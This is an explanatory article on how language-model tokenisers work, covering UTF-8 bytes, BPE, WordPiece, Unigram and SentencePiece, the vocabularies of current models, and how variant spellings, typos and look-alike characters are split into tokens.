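# Tokenisation and its effects on what language models recognise

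## What a language model receives instead of letters

Tokenisation turns written text into the units a language model works on. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) first defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, then corrects the definition by replacing words with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and gives the model the number listed for each one. The model receives and outputs only these numbers, never letters, and the tokeniser turns its output back into text. Tokenisation affects how models spell, calculate, continue a half-finished word and handle unusual spellings, and it makes some languages more expensive to process than others.

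OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's open-source tokeniser, uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" to show how a tokeniser converts text into tokens.

### Characters and bytes

On the screen the sentence has 18 characters, counting the two spaces and the exclamation mark. Computers store characters as numbers, and nearly all computers now take these numbers from Unicode, a standard that gives each character its own "code point". Version 18.0, which Unicode (2026) released in September, covers 172,808 characters. Code points are written in base sixteen after the prefix "U+", so the letter t is U+0074, or 116 in decimal. A code point stands for an abstract character, not its shape, so an a in Times Roman and an a in Courier are both U+0061.

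UTF-8, the encoding that almost the entire web uses, stores text as bytes (a byte is eight binary digits and has 256 possible values) and uses fewer of them for low code points. The internet standard, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003), assigns one byte to code points up to U+007F, two up to U+07FF, three up to U+FFFF and four beyond that. If every code point took four bytes, English files would be four times as long as necessary and full of zeros, as an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) points out.

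The letter é shows how the packing works. Its code point is U+00E9, which is 233, or 11101001 in binary. That is above the one-byte limit, so é needs the two-byte pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the eleven x's hold the digits of the binary number. Padding the number with leading zeros to eleven digits gives 00011101001. The first five digits go into the first byte and the last six into the second. The result is 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in base sixteen.

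| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | U+0074 | 74 | 1 |
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | 2 |
| አ (Amharic) | U+12A0 | E1 8A A0 | 3 |
| 日 (Chinese and Japanese) | U+65E5 | E6 97 A5 | 3 |
| 😀 | U+1F600 | F0 9F 98 80 | 4 |

The number of bytes a character takes depends on where its script sits in Unicode. The two-byte range holds only 1,920 code points, as Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) note in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, while the main block of Chinese characters alone has 20,992. A small script can also need three bytes per character if its code points come late in Unicode. Ethiopic, the script of Amharic, is one example. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists it among the three-byte scripts, although Jurafsky and Martin give the rule of thumb that most African scripts take two bytes per character.

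### Tokens and their numbers

All 18 characters of the example are plain English ones, so the sentence is 18 bytes long. The tokeniser of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, groups those bytes into six tokens:

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| "t" | 83 |
| "ikt" | 8251 |
| "oken" | 2488 |
| " is" | 382 |
| " great" | 2212 |
| "!" | 0 |

Each space belongs to the word that follows it. The split in "tiktoken" looks odd because a reader would expect "token" to be one piece. OpenAI's older GPT-4 tokeniser does split it that way, into "t", "ik" and "token". The pieces come from letter statistics, not a dictionary, and the next section explains how.

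A token can also be smaller than a character, because many tokenisers build tokens from bytes. OpenAI runs a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting through the same tokeniser. The second character, 誕, is split across two tokens, with its first two bytes in token 9697 and its last in token 243. The next two characters, 生日, share one token, 128225.

Token numbers are only labels. In this vocabulary the digit 2 is token 17. The model uses each token number as an address in a table, and never adds the numbers together or checks which is larger. The row at that address is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) put the table for a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens at around 70 million numbers, or about 2,000 per token, in a model with 1.7 billion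 trained numbers ("parameters") altogether.

So "tiktoken is great!" enters the model as six rows from a table. Neither the addresses nor the rows contain a field for spelling.

### From embeddings to the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every position in the text and returns a new list for each. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each position's list starts as the embedding of a single token and, through the layers, comes to reflect the surrounding text also.

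Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the layer mixes information from those positions in those proportions. In the example, the third position ("oken") can draw on the first two ("t" and "ikt"), but no position can draw on later ones, because models of this type work from left to right. If the model handles "tiktoken" as one name, it must put that name together in its hidden states from the third position onwards.

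After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores s into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 of coming next after "So long and thanks for". The program that runs the model picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats this process many times to produce a long answer.

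### Where the numbers come from

Pretraining sets the embeddings and all the network's other parameters. The model receives real text, mostly from the web, and at each position it computes probabilities for the next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.8, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens in this way.

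The result is a base model, which can only continue text. It may still answer a question, because answers often followed questions in its training text. To make this reliable, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on a collection of requests and good responses, again by next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin list two later stages, one that trains the model to produce the responses people prefer and one that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

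Developers normally fix the vocabulary before pretraining, and later training stages use the pieces it contains. For instance, a model that learned to refuse a dangerous request learned to do so from particular sequences of token numbers.

### Why not words, and why not letters

Until recently, most language-processing systems used whole words as their units, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) recount in *Between words and characters*. One difficulty with this is that many writing systems do not mark where words begin and end. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, Jurafsky and Martin show a seven-character sentence about the basketball player Yao Ming that has three words by one established standard and five by another.

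The other difficulty is that the list never ends. Shakespeare's works contain about 31,000 different words. A Google collection of a trillion English words contains 13 million, and that count leaves out anything that appears fewer than 40 times. The growth follows a rough law,

|V| = k · N^β

where N is the length of the text in words, |V| is the number of different words in it, and k and β are constants. Reported values of β are often between 0.44 and 0.56. With β at 0.5, a hundred times more text brings ten times more different words, and there is no point at which the supply dries up. A model with a fixed word list will therefore keep meeting words that have no number at all. Jurafsky and Martin give the case of a system whose training text had "low", "new" and "newer" but not "lower". With "low" and "er" in the vocabulary, the problem goes away.

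Using single characters or bytes would also solve it, with a tiny vocabulary, but the sequences would be longer. Our example has 18 characters and six tokens. Attention computes a weight for each position paired with itself and with every earlier one, so six tokens need 21 weights and 18 characters need 171. The gap is wider in ordinary prose. Gigant and colleagues measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token by running the Llama 3 tokeniser on 50,000 samples of educational English web text. At that rate, a model working byte by byte through a long document has almost five times as many positions to process and more than twenty times as many attention weights to compute.

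Subwords are a compromise between single letters and whole words. Common words get a token of their own, and rare ones are split into several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 32,000 to 128,000 entries as the usual size of a subword vocabulary, compared with more than 500,000 for a vocabulary of whole words. GPT-4o's vocabulary is larger than the usual range, with about 200,000 entries.

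Shorter sequences explain only part of the success of subwords. Gigant and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter byte-level model the supposed advantages of subwords one at a time. In one run they packed four bytes into each position for the first 50,000 training steps, so that the model processed four times as much text for the same computation. After they switched it back to single bytes, it soon overtook a model that had trained on single bytes throughout. In another run they kept single bytes but marked where the Llama 3 tokeniser would have begun each token. This also helped, and some of the benefit remained when they removed the marks at test time. Marking the ends of tokens helped more while the marks were present, but only because end marks reveal something about the next byte (a space, for example, can only come right after an end mark), and the benefit disappeared when the marks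 were removed.

Of the other suspected advantages, a bigger embedding table helped only slightly, and training the model to predict a whole subword at once made it worse. The experiment covered one model size and one kind of English text, and most of the changes were in place for only part of the training. Still, the results suggest that the cuts themselves help the model somewhat, probably because they often fall where a unit of meaning begins. If so, a badly placed cut could harm the model, although the experiment did not test that.

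Byte and character models remain uncommon. Jang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this is because such models need more computation and perform worse. Later designs are meant to avoid both problems.

### Likeness has to be learned

A subword tokeniser can turn the same word into different tokens depending on its capitalisation and whether a space precedes it. Jurafsky and Martin ran a nonsense sentence containing "anyhow" twice through GPT-4o's tokeniser. At the start of the sentence, capitalised, the word became two tokens, "Any" and "how", numbered 11865 and 8923. Near the end, in lower case and after a space, it became the single token 147065. Where a person sees a repeated word, the model receives three numbers, and nothing in them indicates that the third is related to the first two.

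The embeddings do not help at first either, because training normally starts with random values. The usual measure of likeness between embeddings is the cosine, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For two random lists of 2,000 numbers it is close to 0, typically about 0.02 or −0.02. This is as true of "how" and " anyhow" as it is of "how" and "!".

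Any similarity between two tokens' embeddings in the trained model must come from the training text, mainly from the contexts in which the tokens appear. Tokens that appear among similar neighbours get similar updates during pretraining, so their embeddings become more alike. This doesn't depend on spelling. "Hard" and "difficult" share only one letter, but their embeddings can become similar because people use both words to describe hills and decisions. The same can happen with two spellings of one word if the training text contains enough of both.

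If this account is right, models should cope well with variation that is common in their training text and worse with variation that is rare, even where a human reader finds the two equally easy. "Anyhow" and "anyhow" are both common, so a model has many chances to learn that they are the same word. It has far fewer chances to learn from a rare misspelling, a word in decorative letters or a word from a language with little text online.

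## How tokenisers choose and apply their pieces

A tokeniser works in stages, and a choice at any stage can change where the text is split. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) gives an example of each stage. A normaliser puts the text in a standard form, and might turn "HELLO World" into "hello world". A pre-tokeniser splits the result into chunks, "hello" and " world". The segmentation algorithm then replaces each chunk with one or more tokens from the vocabulary. Here each chunk becomes a single token, and the two are numbered 9906 and 1917. A further step can add special tokens, such as one marking the start of the text. When the model answers, a decoder turns its token numbers back into text.

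Developers write the rules for the first two stages by hand, but the vocabulary usually comes from a program that counts letter sequences in a large sample of text. People call this "training" the tokeniser, although it involves no neural network.

### Normalisation

Unicode has more than one way to write some characters. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9 or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The two look identical on screen but have different bytes. A tokeniser without a normaliser treats them as different text, so its vocabulary can end up with two "é" tokens, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*, which compares fourteen tokenisers.

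Unicode defines standard forms that remove such differences. NFC joins letters and accents into one code point where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC joins them and replaces many special characters with plainer ones, so the full-width Latin letters in Japanese text become ordinary letters. Hugging Face's *Components* lists lower-casing as another common step and notes that the stage is optional.

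Normalisation gives variants of a word the same tokens, but it can destroy information. NFKC turns a superscript ² into an ordinary 2, so "10²" reaches the model as "102". Lower-casing removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish". Several large models use tokenisers that do little or no Unicode normalisation. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 do none, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 tokeniser applies only NFC.

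### Pre-tokenisation

The pre-tokeniser splits the text into chunks, and no token can span more than one chunk. Most tokenisers place a boundary between words, so they cannot have a single token for "New York", however often the two words appear together. Some newer designs lift this restriction.

The rules also keep the vocabulary from filling up with near-duplicates. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that BPE created separate entries for many versions of common words, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They stopped it from joining characters of different categories, such as letters and punctuation, but still allowed a space to join the word after it. This exception greatly reduces the number of tokens in ordinary prose, but it also means that a common word often has two tokens, one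 with a space in front and one without.

Later tokenisers changed the details. The table shows how four sets of rules, as Altıntaş and colleagues describe them, split the sentence "We'll pay $1337." The sign ␣ stands for a space, and a dot separates the chunks.

| Rules | Chunks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | We · 'll · ␣pay · ␣$ · 1337 · . |
| GPT-4 | We · 'll · ␣pay · ␣$ · 133 · 7 · . |
| GPT-4o | We'll · ␣pay · ␣$ · 133 · 7 · . |
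| Qwen 3 | We · 'll · ␣pay · ␣$ · 1 · 3 · 3 · 7 · . |

GPT-2 and GPT-4 can never have a token for "We'll", because their rules cut before the apostrophe. GPT-4o can have one if the word is frequent enough. The rules for digits differ more, which matters for arithmetic. GPT-4 cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and Qwen 3 cuts it into single digits. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, has no special rule for digits, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that mix letters and digits.

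A token can't be larger than a chunk, but it can be smaller. GPT-4's rules split "username12345" into the chunks "username", "123" and "45". If the vocabulary has no "123", the algorithm has to split that chunk again, perhaps into "1" and "23".

Runs of spaces matter mostly for computer code. Python, for example, uses indentation to show which lines belong together. GPT-2's tokeniser uses a token for each space of the indent, so programs take up many tokens. Multilingual BERT, a Google model for analysing text, reduces every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to one space, so the program's structure is lost before the text reaches the model. Most newer tokenisers keep the run as a chunk and learn tokens for common lengths.

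### Building a vocabulary with BPE

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to save disk space. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, looked for the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file and replaced every occurrence with a byte value the file did not use. He repeated this until no frequent pair or free value remained. In his example, the string ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, and then XYYD when Y replaces XC. Since a replaced pair can include earlier replacements, the pieces can grow fast, and ten rounds are enough to shrink a run of 1,024 identical bytes to one.

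Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, turned this into a method for splitting words. Translation systems of the time typically had fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and German text often contained words that were not on them. Of 100 rare words in their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and a translator could work out most of the 100 from their parts. The researchers kept Gage's loop but merged characters instead of bytes. They also gave every merged piece a new symbol, so they could not run out of symbols, and saved the list of merges to use on new text.

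The procedure has four steps:

1. Split every word of the training text into characters. These characters are the starting vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs, without looking across word boundaries.
3. Join the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, add the new piece to the vocabulary and record the merge.
4. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary has the size the developer wants.

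The sample program in "Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" runs on a training text with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. It also adds an end-of-word mark, left out here. The text has 79 letters, ten of them different. The pairs e–s and s–t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and w–e comes next with eight. If ties go to the pair that appears first, the program merges e and s first.

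| Merge | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w · l o w e r · n e w es t · w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w · l o w e r · n e w est · w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w · lo w e r · n e w est · w i d est |
| lo + w → low | 7 | low · low e r · n e w est · w i d est |

Each merge changes the counts for the next one. The pair w–e falls from eight to two after the first step, because the second e of "newest" is now part of "es", and w–e is never merged afterwards.

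After four merges, the vocabulary has 14 pieces and the text is 47 tokens long. BPE uses no rules of grammar, but it has produced the English ending "-est" because those letters often occur together. The piece "es" was needed to build "est" and stays in the vocabulary, though it no longer occurs by itself in the training text.

Three more merges would make "newest" a single token, and after twelve merges in total, each of the four words would be a single token. The only setting is the number of merges, each of which adds one piece to the starting vocabulary.

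Sennrich and colleagues' subword systems beat a word-based system with a back-up dictionary by up to 1.1 BLEU points on English–German translation and up to 1.3 on English–Russian. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. The gain for German came partly from rare words. The dictionary system did slightly better than the best BPE system on words that never occurred in the training text.

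They also noticed that if the two languages have separate merge lists, the same name can be split differently in each, which makes it harder for the model to learn how the pieces correspond. They therefore learned one list from both languages together. For Russian, they first rewrote the words in Latin letters, learned the merges, and then converted the merges back into Cyrillic.

### Encoding new words

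To encode a new word, BPE splits it into characters and applies the saved merges in the order it learned them, without any new counting. The next table shows the four merges applied to "lowest", which was not in the training text, to the misspelling "lowst" and to the capitalised "Lowest". For this example, the starting vocabulary also contains a capital L.

| After merge | lowest | lowst | Lowest |
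|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w e s t | l o w s t | L o w e s t |
| es | l o w es t | l o w s t | L o w es t |
| est | l o w est | l o w s t | L o w est |
| lo | lo w est | lo w s t | L o w est |
| low | low est | low s t | L o w est |

The tokeniser splits lower-case "lowest" into "low" and "est", as a linguist would. A model that has learned something about both pieces can use that knowledge to help interpret the word when it is new.

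The misspelling "lowst" is one letter shorter than the correct word but takes one more token. Without the e, neither of the first two merges applies, so s and t stay separate. There is no "st" piece only because of how the tie was broken. If s + t had been merged first, the first two merges would have produced "st" and "est", and "lowst" would have become "low" and "st".

The capital letter changes the split more. The tokeniser treats L and l as unrelated characters, so it cannot form "lo" and therefore cannot build "low". The letters o and w stay separate because BPE never learned to join them to each other. The word now takes four tokens instead of two, and only "est" is unchanged.

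Different training text would have led the tokeniser to split words differently. If "lowest" had also occurred eight times, the first four merges would have been the same, but the fifth would have joined "low" and "est" into one token. "Lowest" with a capital would still take four tokens. Training text affects full-scale tokenisers in the same way. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the typing error "teh", which is more likely to have its own token if the tokeniser learned from ordinary web pages than from carefully edited text. Frequency probably also explains why " anyhow" is one token in GPT-4o and "Anyhow" is two.

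A sample that covers many languages contains a larger number of frequent sequences, so developers usually enlarge the vocabulary to fit more of them. Google used 32,000 entries for its mainly English model, T5, and about 256,000 for the multilingual version, mT5.

### Starting from bytes

"Lowest" could be split into tokens only if the starting vocabulary included the capital L. A vocabulary built from characters cannot represent any character it does not list. T5's tokeniser, for instance, has no curly brackets, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages.

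Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary from the 256 possible bytes, so its tokeniser can encode any text. Starting from every Unicode character would have required more than 130,000 entries in 2019, before any merges. Adding 50,000 merges and a special token for the end of a document to the 256 bytes gives a vocabulary of 50,257 entries.

Byte-level BPE runs the same merging loop on bytes. The letter é starts as two bytes, C3 and A9, and becomes one token once that pair is frequent enough to merge. A rarer character may never be merged into a single token, which is why the Japanese character 誕 is split across two tokens in OpenAI's birthday greeting.

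Other tokenisers build their vocabulary from characters but add the 256 possible bytes, so that they can spell out any character that is missing. This is called byte fallback. Of the fourteen tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, only two cannot represent every character. Multilingual BERT replaces a missing character with a special "unknown" token, and TokenMonster ignores it.

### WordPiece

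Google's WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it has a different idea of which pair deserves to go first. Google developed it for Japanese and Korean speech recognition and later used it in translation and in BERT. The company has never released the training program. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the aim in two ways, as maximising the probability of the training text under a language model and as leaving the text with as few pieces as possible, and neither amounts to a recipe. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* therefore presents its scoring rule as a best guess:

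score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The rule favours two pieces that are rarely seen apart. In the four-word training text, e occurs 17 times and s nine times, so e + s, BPE's first choice, scores 9 / (17 × 9) = 1/17. The letters i and d occur three times each, always together in "widest", and score 3 / (3 × 3) = 1/3. WordPiece would merge them first, although BPE puts the pair near the bottom. The next three merges would be "lo", "st" and "low". (Real WordPiece also distinguishes pieces at the start of a word from pieces inside it by putting ## before the latter. The calculation ignores this, and with the marks the order would change.)

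WordPiece saves only the finished vocabulary, without the order of the merges. To encode a word it takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what is left, and so on to the end. This procedure works with any subword vocabulary, however it came about, as *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) notes. With the four merges above, the results differ from BPE's on both words:

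| Word | BPE | WordPiece |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | low · est | low · e · st |
| lowst | low · s · t | low · st |

In this example, WordPiece does better on the misspelling and worse on the correct word, but four training words are far too few to support a general rule.

The two methods can split the same word differently even with identical vocabularies. In Hugging Face's example, the program learns the pieces "gs", "hu" and "hug", in that order. BPE would apply the merges in the same order and split "hugs" into "hu" and "gs", because forming "gs" first leaves no "g" to complete "hug". WordPiece looks for the longest match and gets "hug" and "s".

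If WordPiece reaches a point in a word where no piece fits, it replaces the whole word with the "unknown" token. The example vocabulary has no m, so WordPiece would lose all of "mug", whereas BPE would lose only the m.

A tokeniser's name does not always match the method used to build its vocabulary. Hugging Face's tokeniser library trains its WordPiece vocabularies with BPE, because the company is not sure how Google's program works. The resulting tokenisers use WordPiece's method only to encode text.

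### Unigram and SentencePiece

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, worked in the opposite direction. His Unigram method starts with far too many pieces and throws most of them away. It gives every piece x in the vocabulary a probability p(x), with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and assumes that pieces occur independently of one another. The probability of a segmentation into M pieces is then the product

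P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

and the tokeniser chooses the segmentation for which this product is largest.

Suppose the vocabulary contains all four pieces from the last example, with p(hug) = 0.15, p(s) = 0.05, p(hu) = 0.02 and p(gs) = 0.03. Splitting "hugs" into "hug" and "s" has a probability of 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, while splitting it into "hu" and "gs" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Unigram therefore produces "hug" and "s", but BPE still produces "hu" and "gs" because it applies its merges in a fixed order. With other probabilities, Unigram could produce the same split as BPE. Unigram tends to produce few pieces, since each additional piece multiplies the result by a number below 1, but two common pieces can have a higher combined probability than one rare long piece.

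A word of n letters can be split into pieces in up to 2^(n−1) ways, which means up to eight for "hugs" and more than half a million for a word of 20 letters. To find the best split without trying them all, the tokeniser arranges the possible pieces in a network and finds the best path with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, as *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) describes. The algorithm moves through the word and keeps only the best way to reach each position.

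To find the vocabulary, Kudo begins with all single characters and the most frequent longer sequences in the training text. He then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probabilities that make the training text as likely as possible. The text's score is L = Σ log P(X), where X runs over its sentences and P(X) adds up the probabilities of all the ways to cut X.
2. For each piece, calculate how much L would fall if the piece were missing.
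3. Keep the most valuable pieces, for instance the top 80%, and all single characters.

On the four-word text, "es" and "st" would probably be removed early, because "est" covers them wherever they occur and removing them would hardly lower the score. BPE, by contrast, cannot discard pieces that are no longer useful.

These differences need not affect the model's performance much. In Kudo's translation experiments, BPE and plain Unigram scored about the same. Kudo wanted Unigram because it can rank several segmentations of one text, which lets a developer vary the segmentation during training.

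SentencePiece, an open-source program from Google that is often mentioned together with Unigram, can train either a Unigram or a BPE tokeniser. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, wanted a tool that did not need another program to split text into words first, which is hard in Japanese and Chinese. SentencePiece replaces each space with a visible symbol, ▁, and treats it like any other character. By default it also applies NFKC, and it stores the normalisation rules in the same file as the vocabulary because the rules can differ between versions of Unicode.

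Kudo and Richardson tested the idea on translation between Japanese and English. The system that learned its pieces from raw text scored 21.6 BLEU points when translating into Japanese, against 20.9 when a separate program had first divided the text into words. There was no significant difference when translating into English. The test covered only one language pair and a fairly small collection of texts, but it suggests that the separate word-finding step was unnecessary.

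Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* names T5, ALBERT, mBART and XLNet among the models that use Unigram. Sources disagree about Google's later Gemma models. Altıntaş and colleagues follow Google's report in listing Gemma 2 as Unigram, but add that Hugging Face's version of the model's tokeniser specifies BPE. The company's 2025 guide also shows BPE for Gemma 3.

### Decoding

Turning tokens back into text is simpler than tokenising it. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lecture by Andrej Karpathy, includes a toy tokeniser with one number for each character. Its decoder is a single line of code that looks up the character for each number and joins the characters together. A byte-level decoder joins bytes instead, then reads them as UTF-8. If a token ends in the middle of a character, a program that displays the answer as it arrives must wait for the next token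 to show that character.

Many older tools could not restore the original text. They would turn "Hello world." into "Hello", "world" and ".", with no record that there was a space before "world" but none before the full stop. The decoder had to guess, with different rules for each language. Because SentencePiece keeps spaces as characters, Kudo and Richardson could promise that

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

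The promise covers only the normalised text. If NFKC has turned "10²" into "102", no decoder can bring the superscript back.

The same text can often be built from more than one sequence of tokens. The example tokeniser returns only "L", "o", "w" and "est" for "Lowest", but "low" + "est" and "l" + "o" + "w" + "est" both decode to "lowest". The segmentation that a tokeniser normally returns for a text is the canonical one, and any other that spells the same text is an alternative segmentation. Kudo lists five ways to write "Hello world" with one vocabulary, all of them different inputs to the model, including "Hell" + "o" and "H" + "ello" for the first word.

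### The vocabularies of current models

Nearly all the big text-generating models now use some form of BPE, but their tokenisers differ in almost every other way. The figures below come from Altıntaş and colleagues. XGLM is a multilingual model from Meta.

| Tokeniser | Method | Vocabulary | Unicode normalisation | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | none | kept together before BPE |
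| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | none | no special rule |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | none | groups of three |
| Qwen 3 | BPE | 151,646 | NFC | single digits |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | none | groups of three |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | NFKC | no special rule |

Developers often reuse an existing tokeniser instead of training a new one. Meta's OPT models, for example, use GPT-2's. The vocabulary then reflects text that someone else collected for another model.

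Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared the tokenisers of leading commercial and open models in a paper from January. Their opening example is the word "antidisestablishmentarianism":

| Tokeniser | Models that use it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 3 to 4.5 | 9 |
| GPT | GPT-4o, 4.1, 4.5 and 5, and the o-series | 6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 1.5 to 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 5 |
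| Gemini | Gemini 2 and 2.5 | 5 |
| Grok | Grok 3 and 4 | 5 |

The token count for Claude is uncertain. The paper's text gives 9, but its diagram of the cuts shows 8 for Claude 4.5 and marks that number as an estimate.

A single long word is a poor measure of a tokeniser. Roberts and colleagues also ran the 10,000 most frequent English words through each one. A common rule of thumb is 0.75 words per token. Claude's and Gemini's tokenisers both average clearly more than that on the 5,000 most frequent words, although they are at opposite ends of the table above. DeepSeek's tokeniser, which needs only five tokens for the long word, averages closer to 0.6 words per token over the whole list. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, the average drops to between 0.35 and 0.45.

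A larger vocabulary doesn't always split a text into fewer tokens. The sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" takes 15 tokens in GPT-4 and 16 in GPT-4o, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. GPT-4o's extra entries had to cover many languages and kinds of text, and they evidently didn't shorten the encoding of this sentence.

The number of characters per token depends more on the kind of text than on the tokeniser. Roberts and colleagues measured it for samples of eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code, digits of π and emojis. On emojis and digits, the tokeniser with the most characters per token had about twice as many as the one with the fewest. On the other kinds of text, the gap was roughly 20 to 50%. But for most tokenisers, the difference between emojis and essays or code was nearly tenfold.

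The counts date from November 2025 and do not cover the models of 2026. They may not hold for later models, because a new model can use a new tokeniser, as happened when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Companies state limits on prompt length in their own tokens, so two models with the same limit can accept quite different amounts of text. Similarly, the same text can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

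## When one word is written in different ways

Surface variants are spellings that a person reads as the same word but that a tokeniser can turn into different tokens, such as "doctor", "Doctor" and "doctro".

The table gives an example of each common kind of variation. The tokens for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o come from Altıntaş and colleagues. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the dialect example as an illustration. ByT5 is a Google model with one token for every byte. The "four-merge" tokeniser is the small BPE example built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", here starting from bytes.

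| Kind of variant | Usual form | Variant | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading space | hello | ␣hello | Gemma 2 |
| Capital letter | hello | Hello | Gemma 2 |
| British spelling | color | colo · u · r | BPE trained only on "color" |
| Dialect | doing | do · in | illustration |
| Typing error | doctor | doct · ro | GPT-4o |
| Missing accent (Romanian "fată") | f · a · t · C4 · 83 | f · a · t · a | ByT5 |
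| Styled letters (𝕝𝕠𝕨𝕖𝕤𝕥) | low · est | 24 single bytes | four-merge |
| Look-alike letter (Cyrillic о) | low · est | l · D0 · BE · w · est | four-merge |

The British example works like "Lowest" in the last section. A BPE program trained only on the spelling "color" builds it up through "co", "col" and "colo". The last merge joins "colo" to "r", but in "colour" the next letter is "u", so the word is left as three tokens, "colo", "u" and "r". With a larger vocabulary, the rarer form can get a token of its own. Wegmann and colleagues trained a tokeniser with 32,000 entries that splits the British word "jumper" into " j" and "umper", and one with 64,000 that keeps it whole. The typing error "teh" also becomes a single token at 64,000.

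For some dialect words, the pre-tokeniser matters more than the size of the vocabulary. "Y'all" is one token in a tokeniser that cuts only at spaces, but three under GPT-2's rules, which separate the apostrophe from the letters. Many dialects also have no standard spelling, so no single form is frequent enough to get its own token. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on language models and non-standard language, cites earlier work in which models did worse on closely related varieties when the tokeniser split more of the words.

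A missing accent can turn one word into another. In Romanian, "fată" means "a girl" and "fata" means "the girl", while "în" means "in" and "in" means "flax". *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, points out that a model must use context to tell these words apart when the writer leaves out the accents. Models can often do this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025), models correctly restored the marks on ș and ț 98.7% of the time in lower case and 94.6% in capitals.

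The last two rows of the table use characters that look like ordinary Latin letters but are different characters. The Cyrillic о is U+043E and takes two bytes, D0 and BE. With it, the four-merge tokeniser can't build "lo" and therefore can't build "low", but it still builds "est". The double-struck letters in the row above take four bytes each, and none of the merges apply to them.

Ordinary text software has the same difficulty. *Data interference* (2025) tested programs that linguists use to search large text collections. Two of them treated 18 look-alikes of each capital letter as 18 different characters, and their searches for "fi" missed words written with the single joined character ﬁ.

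### Several tokens for one word

Joining each space to the word after it saves tokens but adds near-duplicates to the vocabulary. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) counts as many as six forms of a word: "the", "The" and "THE", each with and without a space in front.

*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) measured how common near-duplicate tokens are. In a small vocabulary, ignoring spaces at the edges of tokens would remove about 10% of the entries, and ignoring capitals and plural endings as well would remove about 29%. In the vocabularies of large models, ignoring all three would remove around 40%.

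Each version of a word gets only part of that word's training examples. Rabe (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, notes that a model has to learn the word's spelling again for each version. This probably does little harm for a common word.

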